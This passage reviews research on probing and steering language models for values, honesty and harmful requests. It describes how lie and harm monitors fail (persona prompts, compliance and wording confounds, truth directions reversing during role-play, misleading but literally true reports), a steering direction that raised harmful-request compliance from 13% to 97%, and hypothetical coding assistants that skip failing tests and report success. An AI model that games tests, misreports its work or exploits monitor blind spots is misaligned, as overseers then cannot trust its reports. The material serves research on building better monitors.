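The paper includes two bodily values, satiety and rest, but it doesn't compare them with the abstract values, and it gives the scores for individual values only as heat maps. Two bodily values would be too few for a firm conclusion anyway, and the texts about them are not especially bodily. The printed story for rest is about a power grid under stress, and the one for satiety is about a treasure hunter who realises that he enjoyed the search more than the gold. The best layers for steering in one 36-layer model were also similar, at 24 for satiety, 26 for rest, and between 23 and 25 for the other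 eight values.

Zhang and colleagues then steered the models using the probes' directions. Steering a model towards a value made it more likely to judge that an event was related to that value and to choose the option that reflected it. In one dilemma, a model had to pick a restaurant for friends with different dietary needs. Without steering, it chose a popular place and left those with restrictions to check the menu. When steered towards equality, it chose a restaurant with plenty of options for everyone.

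Steering had no clear effect on judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable representational anchors". A simpler explanation, which their own analysis supports, is that the models were already almost certain whether a description concerned a given value, so steering had little room to change the answer. For events and decisions, the researchers had removed the cases in which a model was that certain. A fair comparison would use descriptions and events about which the models were equally unsure.

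The effect on decisions also needs a control for option order, because the prompt that generated the dilemmas put the behaviour reflecting the value first, as option A. A direction that only made a model favour the letter A would produce the same shift. Repeating the experiment with the options swapped would test for this.

### Opposed values that lie close together

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values predicts more specifically how values relate. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, is next to universalism, which extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Security conflicts with self-direction, which means thinking and acting independently.

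In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each value and compared the probes' directions. In Llama 2, values from the same part of the circle had similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with human understanding, which they consider a safety risk.

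The way they built the training examples may explain the similarity. GPT-4o wrote texts that promoted each value, with instructions suggesting "a satisfying conclusion", and then rewrote them to express resistance to it. All ten directions could therefore share a component for promoting something rather than resisting it. Suppose each direction is the sum of this shared component and an equally long component specific to the value, at right angles to it. If the specific components of two values have a cosine of *c*, the full directions have a cosine of

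*(1 + c)/2*

Two values whose specific components point in substantially opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.5, would then have an overall cosine of 0.25.

Jin and colleagues took more care than most to control the topic. When they asked GPT-4o for texts for and against security, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the supporting texts were not among the most frequent in the opposing ones. These included "digital" and "financial", so a probe could have picked up the topic of computer security instead of the value. Rewriting each supporting text into a matching opposing one reduced the number to 8. The remaining words included "safe" and "secure", which are hard to avoid in a text that promotes security, but a probe could still easily rely on them.

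People and models also confuse neighbouring values when they label texts. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) asked 20 models to name the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models gave the reference answer 68% of the time, and about half of their errors went to a neighbouring value, twice the share expected from their general preferences for certain answers. Two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. Two other models supplied the reference answers, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two models agreed, which may have made the task easier for models.

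Because people disagree so much, overlap between two value directions doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents them poorly. A text about feeding refugees can express both benevolence and universalism, so scoring against a single label will count a sensible answer as an error. Confusing these two values may be harmless in a monitor, but confusing protecting people with dominating them would matter much more. The models in this study often labelled texts about security as texts about power.

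### Values with and without instructions

A model can express a value with or without being instructed to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two cases using 26,334 queries from real chatbot conversations. They collected some answers after telling the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's values, and others without that instruction. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers took the difference of means between answers that did and answers that didn't.

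The unprompted and prompted directions for the same value partly overlapped. When Han and colleagues steered a Qwen model with them, its average score for the chosen value on a six-point English questionnaire rose by 1.86 with the unprompted direction and 2.44 with the prompted one. After they removed the overlap from each direction, the unprompted one raised the score by only 0.23. The prompted one still raised it by 1.31, so prompting evidently adds something else that affects the answers.

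The prompted direction for a value differs from the unprompted one partly because it includes a general tendency to follow instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then steered models along the average difference while prompting the models to comply with harmful requests. In a Llama model, this raised the success rate of these attacks on one test set from 13% to 97%.

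A monitor built from instructed behaviour may partly detect obedience. If a developer trains a probe on lies that a model was told to tell and on honest answers it gave without instruction, the probe could miss a lie that the model tells without being told to.

The part the two directions shared looked more like a representation of the values themselves. Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for all ten values in two dimensions and found that they matched the four broad regions of Schwartz's circle well. This seems to conflict with the closeness of opposed values in Llama 2, but the two results may be compatible. Han and colleagues used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average of all the directions first, and this would remove any component common to all ten values. The studies also used different models and training examples.

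### Which value moves the model

Recognising a value in a text is different from detecting the value behind a model's own choice. Most of the directions in these studies come from text that describes or promotes values, and some of the steering examples show that such a direction can be only loosely related to good conduct. In one of Zhang and colleagues' stories, a book reviewer praises a mediocre novel to help his career. Steering towards integrity made the model say that the story was related to integrity, which is true only because the reviewer lacks it. A monitor based on this direction might give high scores to both honest and corrupt reviews.

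Han and colleagues' unprompted answers are closer to what a monitor would process, because the model wrote them in response to ordinary queries. But much of the signal may come from the topic rather than the value. Questions about family probably lead to more answers that express benevolence than questions about software do, and averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove a systematic difference like this. A stricter comparison would use several answers to the same question, some that express the value and some that don't.

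Steering can't fill this gap by itself, because a direction that changes a decision when researchers add it may play no part in the model's decisions without steering. In another of Zhang and colleagues' dilemmas, a manager asks the model to stay for an important meeting on the evening it has promised to help a friend prepare for an interview. Without steering, the model chose to stay for the meeting. When steered towards integrity, it kept the promise, but its explanation began with being "a loyal friend". To find out whether integrity, loyalty or something else causes such a choice, researchers could take cases where the model keeps its promise without steering, remove one direction at a time, and see which removal changes the decision.

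## Honesty as one direction or several

Honesty is easier to study than loyalty or courage because researchers can check many statements against the facts. Most probes for honesty therefore start from true and false statements, although a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

### Early truth directions

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups reported that true and false statements produce distinguishable activations in language models. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small networks on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a subject left out of training. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe was enough to tell true statements from false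 ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probes classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell below 50% in five of six tests. They retrained the probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another subject, but accuracy reached only 53% to 63%.

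Probes that fail on negated statements have not isolated truth. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained much of this failure. Probes trained only on affirmative statements mix truth with a second direction, which depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Adding negated examples to the training data separates the two.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Later papers disagreed about whether a model has one truth direction or many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that some directions work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one.

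They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and assembled true and false statements of five types. Definitional statements included "A triangle has three sides", and empirical ones concerned facts such as the boiling point of water. Logical statements were about what follows from what, and fictional ones were about invented worlds, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. Ethical statements described conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information, and counted as "true" if people generally accept that conduct as right.

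Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, the model answered science and mathematics questions on its own, then again after a user who claimed expertise had proposed an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For what they call expectation-inverted lies, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects falsehoods, true statements count as lies.

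Linear probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 within each of the five types of truth, including the ethical statements. A probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies.

Because the labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, a probe that always followed the literal truth would score near 0, and a probe that detected broken expectations would score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they did neither consistently.

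Some of the sycophantic lies, by contrast, may not be lies. When a user with a doctorate in mathematics gives an answer, the model has some reason to adopt it, and adopting it sincerely isn't lying. If the set contains many such cases, a good lie detector should do badly on it. A probe trained on this set did well, but it could have been detecting deference to the user instead of lying.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. But the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test. It may also combine several separate directions, since their average can still detect each kind of lie if the separate signals are strong enough. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie, and Ying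 and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds.

They found more direct evidence for a mixture of general and dataset-specific directions by removing directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained another. The first of these general directions classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the general directions and some that only a few datasets shared, they could still train an accurate probe for each dataset, but it performed close to chance on all the other datasets. Some of the remaining directions may reflect quirks in the wording, because a language model wrote most of the statements.

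In another test, they erased all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own type and some others, but failed on the rest. The types therefore overlap unevenly, and erasing one damages some more than others.

### A better measure of overlap

The ordinary cosine had made truth directions look more scattered than they are. It counts all dimensions equally, even those in which activations hardly vary and which therefore can't affect a probe's decisions. In Ying and colleagues' data, activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They therefore weighted the cosine of two directions *a* and *b* by the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the test activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

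*cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)*

Suppose that probe *a* is (1, 2) and probe *b* is (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, so they appear to disagree. If the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, the weighted cosine is 96/104, or 0.92. The probes would give almost the same ranking, because nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate, which both weight equally.

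The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One of those probes was trained on the same kind of statement as the test examples and sorts them almost perfectly, so any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well. This makes the close fit less surprising. A developer can't use the measure to predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, because it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

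The overlap also depended on how the model had been trained. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models flatter users more. The comparison shows only that the two changes occur together, so learning to flatter could instead have caused the separation. Either way, a developer who retrains a model can't assume that an old truth probe will detect sycophantic lies as well as it did before.

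### When a lie probe detects something else

A probe can transfer perfectly between subjects without detecting honesty. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about 12 facts from one subject, then tested it on 12 facts from another. It scored 1.000 in all six pairings of geography, science and history. But every false answer came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have detected the game. That could explain why it scored at least 0.965 at every layer, even the earliest ones, where a model has done little of the processing needed to compare an answer with stored facts.

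The template may not be the whole explanation. Nyoma also transferred probes to other model families, where they scored 0.933 on average, and 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The second score is clearly lower but still far above chance.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what lie probes detect. The researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half from these personas and half from the ordinary assistant answering the same questions truthfully. They counted the personas' false claims as lies because the claims contradict what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

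In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the nine linear probes tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Eight came from earlier work, and the ninth was a version of one of these adapted to chat. But each honest answer followed an ordinary prompt and each false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, several probes fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

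Von Klinski and colleagues then built three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds a false answer more likely than a true one.
- In the persona belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but has no instruction to say it.
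- In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model gives 13 in round brackets or 11 in square ones.

The table shows the AUROC of each probe in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
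| True and false facts | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same facts, adapted to chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
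| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| One question: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| One question: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. All but one scored below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception ranked every answer the wrong way round on persona belief. Assistant training probably explains the compliance result, because it teaches models both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so in ordinary examples a truthful reply is usually obedient too. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since the probe with the largest training set, 129,776 replies that repeat or contradict the prompt, had the lowest compliance score.

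The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In some of the training examples, a system prompt called for the false answer, so the true answer was not the obedient one. The probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 under the persona prompts is better evidence, because its training data contained no personas.

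Other confounds probably remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads answers to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

Even the new probe detects only false statements, not dishonesty in general. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, if a coding assistant skips the tests it expects to fail and then reports "All the tests I ran passed", the report is misleading but contains no false statement for such a probe to detect.

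### When the truth seems to disappear

Poorly chosen examples can also make a model seem to have stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the correct value but tell a rival the opposite. After training, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

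The probe may have learned to detect the answer the game requires, which would explain this result more simply than the model hiding what it knows. With allies, the required answer and the true bit are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With rivals, they are always opposites, so a probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of the truth must score 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer.

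The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which could explain some of the improvement. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit, which the prompt stated outright. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which simple copying wouldn't explain. But none of the models lied reliably about a bit they had to infer.

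Retraining a probe for every new condition can produce a similar illusion. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of a system prompt on a Llama model without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, both probes sorted conversations with allies perfectly, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Freezing isn't always safer, though, because probes trained where the bit was stated and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it.

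### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction can change its meaning while the model's weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". At the start of a conversation, a linear probe separated factual answers from non-factual ones cleanly. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed, as did those of an ethics probe trained on questions about right and wrong.

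These probes may have learned which answer the conversation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, to find a factuality direction that still works during opposite day. They tested the new probe on two role-play conversations, one in which the model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

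The chakra conversation is clearer evidence than the consciousness conversation, because it is debatable what counts as a factual answer to a question about a model's experiences. Gemma answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly at the start of a conversation and none after the role-play, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. For questions on the conversation's topic, the probe's scores changed with what the model would say in its current role.

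Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than a change of belief does. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, which the model had apparently written at a user's request, had much less effect than conversations in which it took on a role.

A reversed signal is worse for a monitor than a faded one, because it makes the monitor score false claims as truthful. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models may miss it. But the researchers tried only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself affect which role the model plays. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their new probe only on single questions, so it is unclear whether the probe would still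 work in a conversation like the one about chakras.

### Reading a direction and steering with it

Ying and colleagues' general truth direction worked poorly for changing a model's answers. They steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the odds of the right answer against a plausible wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised those odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

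One explanation they offer is that the test contained only factual questions, while the general direction also carries information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum but the model doesn't use it.

A direction can also be good for reading a concept but bad for changing it. Suppose that dishonest activations differ from honest ones by (1, 1) on average, but the second number also fluctuates for unrelated reasons, with nine times the variance of the first. The best linear probe then uses the direction (1, 1/9), which gives the second number less weight because it is noisier. Adding a multiple of (1, 1/9) to an honest activation doesn't produce a typical dishonest one, because it changes the second number only a ninth as much as the first. Adding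 the difference of means, (1, 1), changes both numbers by the right amount.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a range of directions between these two extremes:

*w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ*

Here *Δμ* is the difference of means, *Σ* is now the covariance within the two groups of examples, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction that largely avoids the noisy dimensions, and a very large one gives the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions when their side effects were equal, measuring side effects by how much steering changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences.

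The best directions for reading truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for reading had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was.

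Sentiment (whether a review was positive or negative) seemed to behave differently at first, because its best probes steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this apparent difference to their use of different texts for reading and steering. The separation is therefore not unique to truthfulness.

Weak steering is thus a poor reason to reject a monitor. In Nyoma's experiments, probes could read the deception direction well, but adding it to honest activations produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in eight attempts. The difference between reading and steering doesn't fully explain Ying and colleagues' result, though, because their specific directions also came from fitted probes and steered better than the general one.

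Reading directions also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models using neutral text with no examples of lies. After transfer through this map, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. A developer who replaces a model might be able to transfer an existing probe this way, but the probe's confounds would transfer too.

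### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

Testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model takes to be false. Levinstein and Herrmann give several reasons why this is hard to establish. A model's reports about its own beliefs are unreliable. A person who keeps buying shares shows that she expects prices to rise, but a model's behaviour is mostly text, which provides less evidence of this kind. Every prompt also supplies a context that affects the answer, so there is no neutral way to ask.

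They reject several arguments that models can't have beliefs, and treat whether models do have them as a largely empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject the argument that models can't represent the world because they only predict words or rely on shallow shortcuts.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex.

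Role-play makes it even harder to label a reply as honest or dishonest. In a widely used honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reassured the President, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. Its reply may not count as a lie, since an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader.

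A prompt may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but it readily dropped the roles from the honesty test when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, the claim is a sincere mistake, and a researcher who labels it as a lie is training the probe on mislabeled data.

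Even with perfect labels, there may be nothing for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often make a particular kind of attack without any internal state that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search. A model could in principle deceive in the same way, without any internal state that represents deception. Smith and colleagues expect that reflexive deception, at least, has no single mechanism.

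One reply is to attribute beliefs to a model only as far as this predicts its behaviour, a view Smith and colleagues themselves adopt. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers.

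For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. A second number per case did not detectably improve the predictions, so these models behaved much as if they had one degree of belief about each case. This is good evidence that belief is a meaningful notion for models. But the questions gave the models no reason to lie, so the results don't show whether a monitor would work when they have one.

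In the experiment, a model's degree of belief also shifted while it reasoned about a case, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to a single conversation than to the model as a whole. Lampinen and colleagues' role-play results suggest the same.

Another reply is to define the target more narrowly, as von Klinski and colleagues do. They count any contradiction of the assistant's default answers as a lie, whatever the model intends. This makes labelling practical, and a reader who believes a persona's false claim is misinformed whether or not the model meant to deceive. But the detector will also flag a model that plays a flat-earther because the user asked it to.

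*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Truth probes often do well on accuracy. The early ones failed on coherence because they couldn't handle negation, and the low scores on sycophantic lies count against uniformity. Evidence about use is mixed, because steering with truth directions has had modest effects.

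Models that take actions as well as produce text may provide better labels for deception. Smith and colleagues note that the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what someone has said. If a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed and then quietly repairs the code that made three of them fail, the repair shows that it had detected the failures.

### How much is due to abstractness

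Many of these failures would also affect a concrete concept if the training examples were equally bad. A probe for bicycles trained on street scenes with bicycles and kitchen scenes without them might flag an empty road, even if the model represented bicycles well.

The repairs support this explanation because they changed only the examples, not the models, and better examples could not have helped if the models had barely represented the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe differed from the older one adapted to chat mainly by adding cases in which the instructions demanded a false answer, and the compliance score rose from 0.11 to 1.00. Ying and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues, in which truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while training on more than 40 varied datasets gave much more reliable results.

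Ying and colleagues' probes also worked on abstract subject matter. They did as well on statements about ethical conduct as on statements about triangles, but the ethical examples were clear-cut, and disputed ones might be harder.

But some of the difficulty is specific to honesty. Anyone can check whether a passage mentions a bicycle by reading it, whereas labeling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model represents as true. Developers also train assistants in a way that usually makes the truthful reply the likely and obedient one too, so they have to construct unnatural examples to separate these properties.

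These difficulties arise mostly because judging honesty requires knowing what the writer believes, not because honesty is abstract. "Duration" is abstract too, but a reader can tell whether a passage is about duration without knowing the writer's beliefs. Drift is harder to attribute to either cause, because Lampinen and colleagues didn't track a concrete concept through the same conversations.

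## Harm and obligation

Harmful requests should be easier to label than lies, because a reader can usually recognise them without knowing what the writer believes. Probes for harmful requests often score almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind as their training data. But these requests tend to contain alarming words, concern topics that developers forbid, and make an assistant refuse. A probe could score well by detecting any of these instead of harm.

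### Harm without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm from refusal by studying cases in which models wrongly refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later because chat software marks the end of the user's turn. At each token, they checked whether the activations for the wrongly handled requests were closer to those for harmful requests that the model refused or to those for harmless requests that it accepted.

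At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of requests grouped mostly by harm. Even harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the full prompt, these requests grouped with the other accepted requests instead. Researchers usually read the last token of the prompt, so a probe meant to detect harm may instead detect refusal. It would then miss the most important cases, the harmful requests that the model complies with.

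Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

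Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a request to make a cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that the request was dangerous. The refusal direction evidently favours negative words regardless of their meaning in context. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's online summary, a reader objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The team agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way, by favouring negative words.

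The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after further training that made models accept harmful requests. A detector based on this signal caught 75% of one group of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, caught 17.8%. These figures are recall, so comparing the detectors also requires knowing how many harmless prompts each one flags.

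### Vocabulary and sentence form

Even when harm is separated from refusal, a probe may be responding to the wording of harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to distinguish malicious prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same collections. The researchers then tested them on three new collections: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely malicious. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes flagged as malicious, as a range across the seven models.

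| Malicious training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

In the second row, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the malicious HarmBench ones in six of the seven models. A badly placed threshold could explain low recall on its own, but not this reversal. The likely cause is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe could separate the training data by detecting questions.

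Several controls support this kind of explanation. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the original collections, usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so instructions for a bomb became instructions for bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

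The training data for these probes included no harmless prompts in the style of the malicious ones, so the probes' failures show the effect of poorly chosen examples, not that the models lack a representation of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the malicious prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones correctly. The researchers conclude that models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding. But they report direct answers only for the original collections, where counting words also works well, so asking about the bread recipes would have been a better test.

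In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace used an even simpler control by testing probes on a model that had not yet learned anything. They studied 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished assistant, and computed a difference of means for each of seven kinds of harm. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training. A network with random weights can't represent harm, but it gives different tokens different activations, so a probe can still distinguish between words.

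When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. On Wang and colleagues' prompts with the harmful content replaced, the scores started near chance and generally rose during training. The rise is good evidence that training taught the model something relevant to harm. But the model may have partly learned which topics are forbidden, since replacing a bomb with a loaf of bread changes the topic as well as the harmfulness.

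### Detecting high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) were more careful about their training examples in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and their probes worked much better on new kinds of text. They also had a different target, high-stakes interactions. An interaction is high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm, so a patient's question about a dangerous dose counts even though nobody intends any harm.

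GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in four languages, with varied lengths, tones and styles. It wrote them in pairs that were as similar as their subjects allowed. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence of illegal chemical dumping, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. McKenzie and colleagues removed texts containing words that gave away the answer, but a classifier that only counted words still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data.

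Their best probe reads every token of a conversation instead of only the last one. It uses two directions, *v* for how high the stakes seem at a token and *q* for how much that token should count:

*score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + a_n(v·x_n)*, with *a_i = e^(q·x_i) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·x_n))*

Here *x_i* is the activation at token *i*, and the weights *a* add up to 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 across six outside datasets, which included medical reports, social media posts and conversations with assistants. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the outside datasets, so the probe must detect more than vocabulary. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

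Wang and colleagues' results differ partly because they kept a fixed threshold when they moved to new data, whereas AUROC doesn't use one. The choice of token may also matter, since probes that read only the last token consistently did badly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

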